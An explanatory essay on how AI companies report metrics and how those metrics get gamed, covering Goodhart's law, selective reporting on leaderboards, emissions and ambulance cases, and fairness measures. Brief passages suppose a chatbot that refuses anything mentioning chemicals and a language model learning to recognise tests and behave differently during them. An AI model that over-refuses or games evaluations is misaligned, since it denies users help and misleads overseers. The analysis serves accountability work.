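# Metrics for AI accountability reporting and how to choose ones that resist gaming

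## What AI companies report in numbers, and for whom

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence publish figures about how their systems behave. A developer might report the share of dangerous requests that its chatbot refuses. A bank might report its lending software's approval rates for different groups of applicants, and a robotaxi operator might report its crashes per million miles. Boards use such figures to supervise managers, investors to judge risk, regulators to check that firms obey the law, and customers to choose which product to trust. Financial and sustainability reporting had decades to settle what to count and how, but AI reporting has had only a few years, and companies still choose most of their own measures. Readers therefore need to know which numbers remain informative when a company has a reason to make them look good.

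### One chatbot, several numbers

A company whose chatbot holds 10 million conversations a month might want to know how often the chatbot responds harmfully, such as by giving working instructions for a weapon or encouraging suicide when a user talks about it. Staff can't read every conversation, so they might read a random sample of 20,000. If they find a harmful answer in 30, the rate is 1.5 per thousand conversations.

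That figure is a metric, a quantity calculated by a fixed rule. The rule covers what counts as harmful, who decides in doubtful cases, how staff draw the sample, and which denominator they use. Changing the denominator changes the figure even if the chatbot stays the same. If a typical conversation contains six answers, and each of the 30 bad conversations contains one harmful answer, the same sample gives 0.25 per thousand answers. If the 10 million conversations come from 2 million people, the 15,000 or so harmful conversations a month could mean that 7.5 in every thousand users had one. A press officer would pick the per-answer figure, though a parent would probably want the per-user one.

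A key performance indicator (KPI) is a metric that an organisation uses to judge its own performance. The harmful-answer rate becomes a KPI when the board asks to see it every quarter. A target is a value that someone is rewarded for reaching or penalised for missing. The board sets a target if it promises the head of safety a bonus for getting the rate below 1 per thousand by December.

The board presumably cares whether people come to harm, but it cannot observe this directly because most users who act on a bad answer will never tell the company. The harmful-answer rate is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that can't be measured directly. Leading indicators, such as a worse result on the tests staff run before releasing a new version, appear before harm occurs, while lagging indicators, such as confirmed injuries to users, count harm that has already happened.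 The harmful-answer rate falls between the two because it measures what the chatbot has already written but gives early warning of what users might do next.

### How an honest number misleads

Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is named for. Gaming, which means improving the reported number without improving what it stands for, undermines validity, but a number can also mislead when everyone involved is honest.

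Suppose the company signs a contract with schools, and the next month brings 10 million extra conversations about homework, none of them harmful. The rate of harmful conversations halves, from 1.5 to 0.75 per thousand. The head of safety receives the bonus, even though the chatbot still produces about 15,000 harmful conversations a month.

Test results can also overstate danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results and safeguards that accompanied a model released in September 2026, includes a safety test built from difficult real conversations in which earlier models had responded poorly. OpenAI ran it without the extra safeguards that protect users of the product, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Reading those rates as the frequency of bad answers in daily use would overstate the danger, perhaps enormously,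 but using them to compare two models in the same table would be more justified. So it makes little sense to call a metric valid without saying what it is valid for. NIST's *Measure*, the US standards agency's guide to measuring AI risks, makes a related point when it advises organisations to assess the "external validity" of every measurement, meaning how far a result from one setting carries over to another.

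Sometimes a metric picks up something that nobody meant to measure. HealthBench is a public test that scores a model's answers to health questions against lists of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy them. OpenAI therefore publishes a second score that corrects for length. On the original HealthBench it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The effect on two of its models is striking:

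| Model | Average answer, in characters | Raw score | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The older model wins on the raw score and loses on the adjusted one. A reader can see this only because OpenAI printed both.

Companies also make plain mistakes. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' work. The system card lists 64.7, after OpenAI corrected a misconfiguration on 22 September. The lower figure presumably dates from before the correction, which would mean OpenAI had understated its model's score.

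Counting rules can matter more than errors of that size. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refuses many questions about biology and cybersecurity, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can then answer in its place. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. The blended score is useful to a customer who receives the substitute answers but not to a researcher studying Fable 5 itself, so both need to know which score they are reading. Readers of OpenAI's launch page also need to know that its scores are the maximum at any "effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. A customer who runs the model at a lower setting may get worse results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike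 Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

### Who reads which document

These figures reach the public through several kinds of document, each with its own readers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, classified these documents in an annex to its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026). The last column below lists the groups it considers primary readers, based on its own judgement rather than a survey.

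| Document | Contents | Primary readers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial filings | Financial performance and risks | Investors, regulators, insurers |
| Sustainability statements under EU standards | Impacts, risks and opportunities | Investors, civil society and labour groups, regulators |
| Voluntary sustainability reports | Impacts of the company on sustainability | Civil society and labour groups |
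| Voluntary AI reports | Governance, strategy and risk management for AI | Civil society and labour groups |
| System cards | How a model works, intended uses, test results, limitations | Regulators, business customers and developers, insurers, safety researchers |
| Transparency reports | Handling of user data, enforcement of content rules | Civil society and labour groups, safety researchers |
| Reports under specific laws | Whatever the law in question demands | Regulators |
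| Incident reports | Failures, malfunctions and unintended harms | Regulators, business customers and developers, insurers, safety researchers |

Most of these documents are voluntary or let the company choose which AI figures to report, although California's SB 53 and the EU's rules on AI now compel some disclosures. Developers put most of their test results in system cards, whose primary readers do not include investors. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) roughly agree with this arrangement. They argue that benchmark scores help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, who need to know where a company's real risks lie and who answers for them. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it, so they are also making the case for its recommendations.) Their argument is reasonable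 for raw scores, but it leaves open who will translate those scores into something investors can use.

The one international scheme for company-wide AI reporting has not filled that gap. The G7 group of large economies began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, launched a framework for organisations to report how they follow the code. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied its first cycle in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk evaluation to labelling AI-generated content, and 24 organisations had submitted answers by late November 2025. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed that with material on particular models,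 and one wrote mainly about its models, so the submissions are often not directly comparable.

The reports contained few numbers. Organisations described their safety tests and their red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results that would show whether any of it worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which were in effect about whether an organisation does something, which invited a yes and a paragraph of description. They also found it unclear who the reports were for.

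The OECD (2026) released version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework on 28 May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. The new version has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (firms that put AI systems to use), which should make it easier to compare similar organisations. It also links to a catalogue of metrics from which organisations can cite the tools they use. The changes the OECD announced do not include a requirement to report figures. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links open, but they do not verify the substance of the answers.

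### Fifty companies and very few numbers

The best evidence on what reaches formal company reports is *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a November 2025 review of 50 companies by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for Partnership on AI. Half were technology companies and half came from other industries such as finance, healthcare, retail and cars. The selection leaned towards the world's largest firms. The review covered more than 200 financial filings, sustainability reports, AI reports and official AI policies, the latest available on 31 July 2025. It excluded websites and publicity material. For each topic, it recorded whether a company covered the topic at all.

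| Topic | All 50 companies | Technology | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws and regulations on technology | 84% | 88% | 80% |
| Cybersecurity breaches, data loss and IT failures | 80% | 92% | 68% |
| Effects on privacy and data protection | 68% | 80% | 56% |
| Fairness, bias or discrimination | 64% | 80% | 48% |
| Accuracy, reliability and robustness | 54% | 68% | 40% |
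| Effects on jobs | 32% | 44% | 20% |
| Environmental harm from AI | 30% | 48% | 12% |
| Effects on national or global security | 6% | 12% | 0% |

The percentages are open to the same doubts as any other metric. The 64% for fairness means that 32 companies used relevant language somewhere. A stock sentence about bias in a list of risks counted as much as a chapter on it, and the reviewers decided borderline cases in the companies' favor. They call the results directional, not precise. If every company in the sample copied one sentence about bias into next year's filing, the figure would rise to 100% without any benefit to applicants, patients or customers.

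Allison-Hope and colleagues found that almost all the disclosures about the effects of AI on people and society were narrative, covering principles, commitments, policies and programmes. They make a stronger claim in the heading over this finding, where they call quantitative metrics "absent". They do not count how many companies gave a figure, so "almost all" is as exact as the evidence gets. They also found that formal reports sometimes mention system cards but do not include the results. A developer may therefore publish dozens of safety scores in a system card while its shareholders read in the annual filing that AI could produce biased output and damage the brand.

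### Why the standards do not fill the gap

Existing reporting standards give little guidance to a company that wants to include AI figures in its annual reports. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which specify what companies must disclose under an EU directive, have no AI topic, even after a revision in July 2026. Neither do the investor-focused standards of the International Sustainability Standards Board, the older SASB standards for 77 industries, or the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, which focus on a company's effects on the economy, people and the environment. All of them allow a company to report on AI if the subject is material, meaning that leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. The company itself decides whether AI is material and which measures to use.

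Partnership on AI published its draft recommendations in July 2026 to help companies apply those standards to AI. The recommendations create no new obligations and follow the four-part structure the big standards share: governance, strategy, managing impacts and risks, and "metrics and targets". Under the last heading, a company would disclose how it tracks whether its approach works, which metrics it uses, and what goals it has set. The suggested subjects include AI system performance, safety and incidents, audit results, effects on jobs, human rights such as privacy and equality, and revenue and costs from AI.

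The draft warns that metrics for AI are at an early stage and that many of the impacts and risks "are not suited to numeric measurement". It adds that a figure may not be material on its own, and that a figure with an explanation is often more helpful for making a decision. That caution seems right. Nobody has a good unit for the effect of a companion chatbot on a lonely teenager, and a company required to produce one would probably count something easier, such as complaints. For such cases, NIST advises organisations to record which risks they will not measure and why, and to list the metrics they considered but did not use. This information makes it harder for a company to mislead readers through what it chooses to count.

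However, the draft names subjects to report on without saying how to calculate the figures, and its caution does not excuse this omission. The company in the chatbot example could satisfy the suggestion to report on "safety" with 1.5 per thousand conversations, 0.25 per thousand answers, or its score on a test that it wrote itself.

### What a reader can do with the number

A reported number has four main uses, and each demands something different of it.

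Companies' rates can be compared only if they are calculated the same way. Suppose a rival reports 0.4 harmful answers per thousand, which looks far better than 1.5. If the rival divides by answers, and its conversations also have six answers each, its rate could be as high as 2.4 per thousand conversations, which is worse than 1.5.

A company's scores can be compared over time only if the measurement method stays the same. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and test questions change, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones. It lists older models' scores beside the new model's, so comparing models within one card is safer than comparing them across cards.

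To judge compliance, a regulator needs a limit and some idea of the margin of error. Thirty harmful conversations in a sample of 20,000 suggest a rate of 1.5 per thousand, but with sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.1. If the legal limit were 2 per thousand, the company's reported rate would be within it, but the regulator couldn't be sure that the true rate was.

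Deciding executives' rewards is the most demanding use of a metric. Partnership on AI suggests that companies disclose how the results of their AI strategy affect executives' performance evaluations, with penalties for breaking commitments on responsible AI. Tying pay to the harmful-answer rate would show that the board takes the rate seriously, but it would also give the people who define "harmful", draw the sample and choose the denominator a personal interest in the result. Those are the conditions for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target.

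## How a measure fails once it becomes a target

In the early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England thought they could predict how much money people would hold from incomes and interest rates. The relationship had been stable for years, so in 1971 the Bank lifted its limits on lending and planned to control the money supply through interest rates instead. Banks then competed for deposits by offering savers better rates, money grew far faster than the equations predicted, and the relationship broke down. Charles Goodhart, who had helped to estimate it, warned in a 1975 paper that a pattern seen in past data will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

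The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort "the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped measuring what the children knew, and the children missed the lessons they should have had.

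Neither man wrote the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities. The slogan differs from Goodhart's original in two ways. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse, while the slogan allows no exceptions. He was also writing about a relationship between quantities, while the slogan is about the measure itself. The Bank could still count money in 1973, but it could no longer use interest rates and incomes to predict the amount.

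Goodhart's version is more useful to someone reading an AI company's report. A safety score is informative only if it is related to how the system behaves with real users, so the question is whether anyone has been trying to raise the score in ways that could weaken that relationship.

### Four ways to break the relationship

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

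The simplest, which they call regressional, needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose a company tests a hundred candidate versions of its chatbot and picks the one with the highest safety score. Each score is partly true quality and partly luck, such as which questions happened to be on the test. The winner is probably good, but it has probably been lucky too. If metric = goal + noise, the noise is independent of the goal, and both average zero, then:

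expected goal at metric value m = m × var(goal) / (var(goal) + var(noise))

"Var" is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically falls from its average. The fraction is the covariance of the goal and the metric divided by the variance of the metric. Because the noise is independent of the goal, the covariance equals var(goal) and the metric's variance equals var(goal) + var(noise). The formula is exact if the goal and the noise both follow a bell curve, and otherwise gives the best straight-line estimate.

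If the standard deviation across the versions is 3 points for true quality and 2 points for noise, the variances are 9 and 4. A version that scores 6 points above average is then likely to be about 6 × 9/13, or 4.2 points, better than average. If the noise had a standard deviation of 6 points, the likely advantage would be only 1.2 points. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no choice of imperfect metric avoids this effect. The highest scorer is still the best choice in both cases, and the company is mistaken only if it expects the full 6 points.

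Extremal failure happens when people push a metric into a range where it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. Among the ordinary chatbots in which people first observed the pattern, those that refuse more dangerous requests might well be safer. But a developer might raise the refusal rate from 95% to 100% by making the chatbot refuse anything that mentions chemicals, including a parent's question about a child who has swallowed bleach.

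A metric can also track a goal because something else produces both, in which case raising the metric does not advance the goal. For example, careful developers may tend to write long system cards and to build safer models. If a board notices this and orders a longer system card, the model will not become any safer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal failure. It can happen because people misunderstand why the metric and the goal went together, or because they fail to foresee what their intervention would change.

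The adversarial variant involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person relying on the metric. If a hospital group announces that it will buy whichever chatbot does best on a particular public test, suppliers can train their models on questions very like those in the test. The hospitals would then choose the supplier that prepared hardest for the test, whose chatbot may not be the best with patients. Manheim and Garrabrant see Campbell's law as closest to this variant. This variant also makes the others worse, since a supplier who knows where a test is noisy or stops working can target those places.

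### The work that nobody measures

A target can do damage even if the metric remains accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple version, the employee has two equally tiring tasks, and only one can be measured. The employee will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the employer can ask for some of each. If the employer then offers a bonus for the measurable task, the employee can earn more without extra effort by moving hours to it, and so moves all of them. A bigger bonus produces more work in total, all of it on the measured task.

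If the business can't do without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary and no bonus, even if the other task can be measured well and the employee would respond strongly to the money. The two tasks compete for the same hours, so a bonus would draw time away from the unmeasured one. A bonus does less harm if work on one task makes the other easier.

A safety engineer at the chatbot company might spend half the week reducing the harmful-answer rate and the other half reading strange user reports that fit no existing category. A bonus for lowering the rate would probably reduce the time spent on those reports, though not to zero, because most engineers care about their work. The rate would improve, but the company would take longer to notice the next new kind of failure. Adding more metrics may not solve this. According to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and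 Hood, 2006), an analysis of targets in English health care, the same model implies that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones would prevent serious distortion.

### From better work to fraud

Suppose the head of safety has until December to bring the rate of harmful conversations from 1.5 to below 1 per thousand. There are several ways to do it:

| Practice | How the rate falls | What changes for users |
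|---|---|---|
| Honest optimisation | Engineers find that most of the harm occurs in long conversations about suicide, and train the model to handle them better | Fewer of them receive harmful answers |
| Selective reporting | Staff draw a sample every week, and the company publishes the best week | Nothing |
| Redefinition | Reviewers stop counting an answer as harmful if it includes a warning | Nothing |
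| Gaming in the narrow sense | Staff sample only conversations in English, so the company moves its best safeguards there from other languages | English speakers are safer and everyone else is less safe |
| Fraud | A manager deletes 12 of the 30 harmful conversations from the records, which brings the rate to 0.9 | Nothing |

Gaming in the broad sense covers every row except the first. The distinctions still matter, because a reader who checks only whether a published figure is true would catch the fraud and miss the rest. The best week's figure and the figure under the new definition are both true, and the English conversations really have become safer.

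Some cases are hard to classify. A company may have a good reason to change a definition, for example if reviewers had been counting quotations from crime novels as harmful. It can show good faith by recalculating last year's figure under the new definition. Selective reporting can also be unintentional, for example if ten teams run tests and only the one with good results tells the press office.

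Bevan and Hood divide people into four groups by motive. Some volunteer their failures, and others try honestly but don't advertise what went wrong. A third group broadly shares the aims behind the target but games it when there is a reason and an opportunity. The fourth and rarest group manipulates data to hide what it is doing. Bevan and Hood worry most that honest managers will learn to game when they see what happens to colleagues who report bad numbers.

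They also describe two habits of Soviet factory managers that heads of safety with bonuses might share. If this year's result becomes next year's target, managers have a reason not to exceed the current target by much. One student of the Soviet economy wrote that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". And if everyone faces the same fixed threshold, those already comfortably past it can let their performance slip. A company with a rate of 0.5 would have no reason to stop it from rising to 0.9.

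### The best of ten runs

Selective reporting is the easiest of these practices to put a number on. Language models give different answers on different occasions, so the same model can get a different score each time it takes a test. Suppose that a model's true score is 80, meaning its average over a very large number of runs, and that single runs vary around this with a standard deviation of 2 points. The company runs the test several times and publishes the best result. If the scores follow a bell curve, it can expect to publish:

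| Number of runs | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 81.1 |
| 5 | 82.3 |
| 10 | 83.1 |
| 50 | 84.5 |

Publishing the best of ten runs gains the company about 3 points without any change to the model. A rival with a better model, whose true score is 82, would on average publish 82 from a single run and appear to be behind. If the first company had published the average of its ten runs, its figure would nearly always have been between 78.7 and 81.3. Ten runs can therefore give a more or less accurate figure than a single run, depending on how the company reports them.

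The result is less clear-cut if the company tests ten different versions of a model and releases the winner. Suppose the versions' true scores are spread around 80 with a standard deviation of 2, and the noise in each run has the same standard deviation. The winner will score about 84.4 on average. By the regressional formula, half of the 4.4-point lead is real, so the winner's true score is about 82.2. The company has found a better model, but it has also overstated that model's true score by about 2 points. The next case was largely a dispute over the size of these two effects.

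### Twenty-seven private versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard, now run by the company LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. By 2025 the media and AI companies were treating the leaderboard as a standard way to compare chatbots.

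In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers had tested unreleased versions on the site under false names and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including versions on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

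As an experiment, they also submitted two copies of the same Cohere model without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A provider that published only the higher score in each pair would have climbed several places.

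LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies test more models because they build more. It also points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the two scores are consistent with equal quality. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because publishing the best of several scores exploits differences that don't reflect quality.

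The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent figures from their simulation. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena objects that any such figure depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release.

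The margins of error on the identical copies, about 21 points either way, allow a rough check. If those are 95% intervals, as is usual, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would beat their average by a little over 20 points. That is far less than 100, but enough to matter on a leaderboard where a 17-point gap contained four models. The operators are right that fresh votes would gradually reduce the advantage, but by then the launch announcement has already gone out with the higher score.

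LMArena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model. This is true of the part of the lead that isn't luck. But "best" here means best at winning votes on Chatbot Arena. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the Llama 4 model behind Meta's high ranking was not the one Meta released to the public, so customers who chose Llama 4 because of its rank were getting a different model. In response to the criticism, LMArena said that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected another 2,000 votes.

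### Diesel cars and ambulances

Two older cases from outside AI offer better evidence because more time has passed. The Volkswagen scandal is the clearer of the two. For several years the company sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

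The laboratories had measured the cars' emissions correctly, so checking the arithmetic or repeating the test would not have revealed the problem. It came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised the test, but a language model might learn to do this without anyone intending it.

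The English ambulance service is a more complicated case, with many organisations, mixed motives and real benefits. Since 1996 its target had been to reach 75% of "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes, but few regional ambulance trusts had come close. In 2002 the government made the target central to its published "star ratings". Trusts that did badly got no stars, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood report that some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but by the end of 2002–03 the worst was at nearly 70%.

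Inspectors then looked at how many calls each trust had answered at each response time. The numbers should decline fairly smoothly as the times get longer. Some trusts instead had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage just after it, which strongly implied that staff had changed times between eight and nine minutes to bring them under the limit. The inspectors found such "corrections" in about a third of trusts. Trusts also disagreed about which emergency calls belonged in category A, with some putting fewer than 10% there and others more than 50%. They did not all start the clock at the same moment either.

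These practices closely match fraud and redefinition in the chatbot example. Some trusts were also alleged to have gamed the target in the narrow sense, by moving ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports a common view among staff that to arrive in "8.01 minutes and save the patient is seen as a failure".

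Their figures also fit what Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. This is the number of trusts that met three standards, out of 32 in the first year and 31 after that:

| Standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes (a key target) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes (not in the ratings) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
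| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes, or 19 in rural areas (a minor target until 2004) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |

Performance improved where managers could lose their jobs for failing, got worse on the minor target, and stayed flat where nobody was scoring it. This is the pattern one would expect if the trusts had taken effort away from less urgent calls, but the table doesn't prove that they did, since demand was also changing.

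Under similar pressure, one major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary report that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and they think the true number was probably higher.

### When a target still does some good

Pressure does not always ruin a measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the gap between the metric and the goal, especially on how often that gap is enormous. A quantity has a light tail if extreme values almost never occur, as with a bell curve, and a heavy tail if they are merely uncommon. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the gap has a heavy tail, because the highest scores then tend to come from huge errors in the metric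 rather than from real quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extended this work to cases where the error is related to the goal. They describe four things that can happen as people push a metric ever higher:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The metric stays correlated with the goal, and the goal rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
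| Weak | The expected goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign. For systems that score above some very high value m, the expected goal is approximately:

m × (var(goal) + cov) / (var(goal) + var(error) + 2 × cov)

where "cov" is the covariance between the goal and the error. When it is zero, the fraction is the same as in the regressional formula. With the earlier variances of 9 and 4, that gives 0.69 of the score. If the test tends to flatter good systems, with a covariance of 2, the fraction drops to 0.65, and if it flatters weak ones, with a covariance of −2, it rises to 0.78. All three values are positive, so a higher score still means a better system on average. What disappears is the ability to rank the systems at the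 top. A buyer choosing from the ten highest scorers would be choosing among good systems but would learn little from their order.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy tail, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected goal then falls towards zero as the score rises. In one version of their example, doubling the score that a system must beat cuts the expected goal to a quarter. An error with a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, because of how the error and the goal are linked.

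These results describe what happens as a score grows without limit, while most AI tests stop at 100%. They still suggest how to read a company's figures. Luck between runs has a light tail, since a model that deserves 80 will hardly ever score 95 by chance. Having the test questions in the training data could add 40 points at once, and it would add most to a weak model, which has more wrong answers to correct. Leaked questions are therefore a much greater concern than lucky runs, at least when the published score is very high.

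The ambulance service also provides some of the best evidence that targets can work. According to Bevan and Hamblin, the inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic "corrections" added at most 6% to a trust's performance, while reported improvements since 1999 were as large as 20%. Altered times therefore can't explain most of the gain in those trusts, although the exact amount is uncertain because it was unclear which calls counted as category A. London's service went from 40% to just over 75% after it improved its planning and management.

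Wales had the same ambulance target, due in the same year, but did not rank its services or shame those that failed. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and to 60% in 2005. The service missed those too, although it spent more per head than rural English services. Hospital waiting lists followed a similar pattern. Bevan and Hood report that by March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. English managers risked their jobs as well as their reputations, and Bevan and Hamblin say that nobody has yet separated the effects of these two threats.

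A serious gap in the comparison is that it covers how fast ambulances arrived but not how many patients lived. The government had said that meeting the target could save as many as 1,800 people a year, but Bevan and Hamblin doubt that faster reported times led so directly to lives saved. Cheating also persisted. In 2006 an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Staff at the Wiltshire trust altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, after inspectors had already identified it as one of the worst offenders.

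Even so, Bevan and Hamblin defend the use of targets with consequences. They argue that people are unlikely to take a measurement system seriously if it gives nobody a reason to game it, so its designers should plan for gaming from the start. The chatbot company could cancel the bonus for a lower harmful-answer rate, which would remove one motive for manipulating the figure, but the Welsh experience suggests that the rate might then stay where it is.

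## Fairness measures and how a company can look fair on them

The selection-rate ratio, also called the impact ratio, is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate of the most favoured group. If a company hires 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. Four US government agencies included this check for discrimination in the guidelines on hiring tests they adopted in 1978, and employers that use AI to choose staff still calculate it.

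Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). But because a low ratio can start an investigation, employers have good reason to stay above 0.80, and the threshold works much like a target.

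### Three kinds of fairness

Unlike the ratio, two other common measures take account of whether the decisions were right. A tool has equal error rates if, in each group, it rejects the same share of capable applicants and advances the same share of applicants who can't do the job. It is calibrated by group if applicants with the same score, such as 70, are equally likely to be capable whichever group they belong to. For a tool that only outputs yes or no, the simplest version of this test is to check whether the same share of the applicants it advances in each group can do the job.

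Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Fifty of the first group could do it but only 20 of the second, perhaps because a careers fair brought in many inexperienced applicants from group B. The company has three versions of its screening software, which treat group A identically and group B differently:

| | Group A | Group B, version 1 | Group B, version 2 | Group B, version 3 |
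|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Capable and advanced | 40 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Not capable but advanced | 10 | 16 | 4 | 22 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Share of capable applicants rejected | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of other applicants advanced | 20% | 20% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Share of advanced applicants who are capable | 80% | 50% | 80% | 45% |

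Version 1 has equal error rates, version 2 passes the calibration test, and version 3 narrowly satisfies the four-fifths rule. Each fails the other two tests. The company could choose any of them and truthfully publish only the measure on which that version looks fair.

Better engineering would not remove the conflict. In version 2, the software advances 16 capable people from group B. If they are to make up 80% of those it advances, there is room for only four others, out of 80 who can't do the job. In group A there are 40 capable people and so room for ten others, out of 50. The rates of wrongly advanced applicants, 5% and 20%, differ because the groups contain different shares of capable people, known as their base rates. In general:

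share of others advanced = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

where p is the base rate, v is the share of advanced applicants who are capable, and t is the share of capable applicants who advance. If v and t are the same for both groups but p is not, the left-hand side has to differ, unless the software never advances the wrong person or never advances a capable one.

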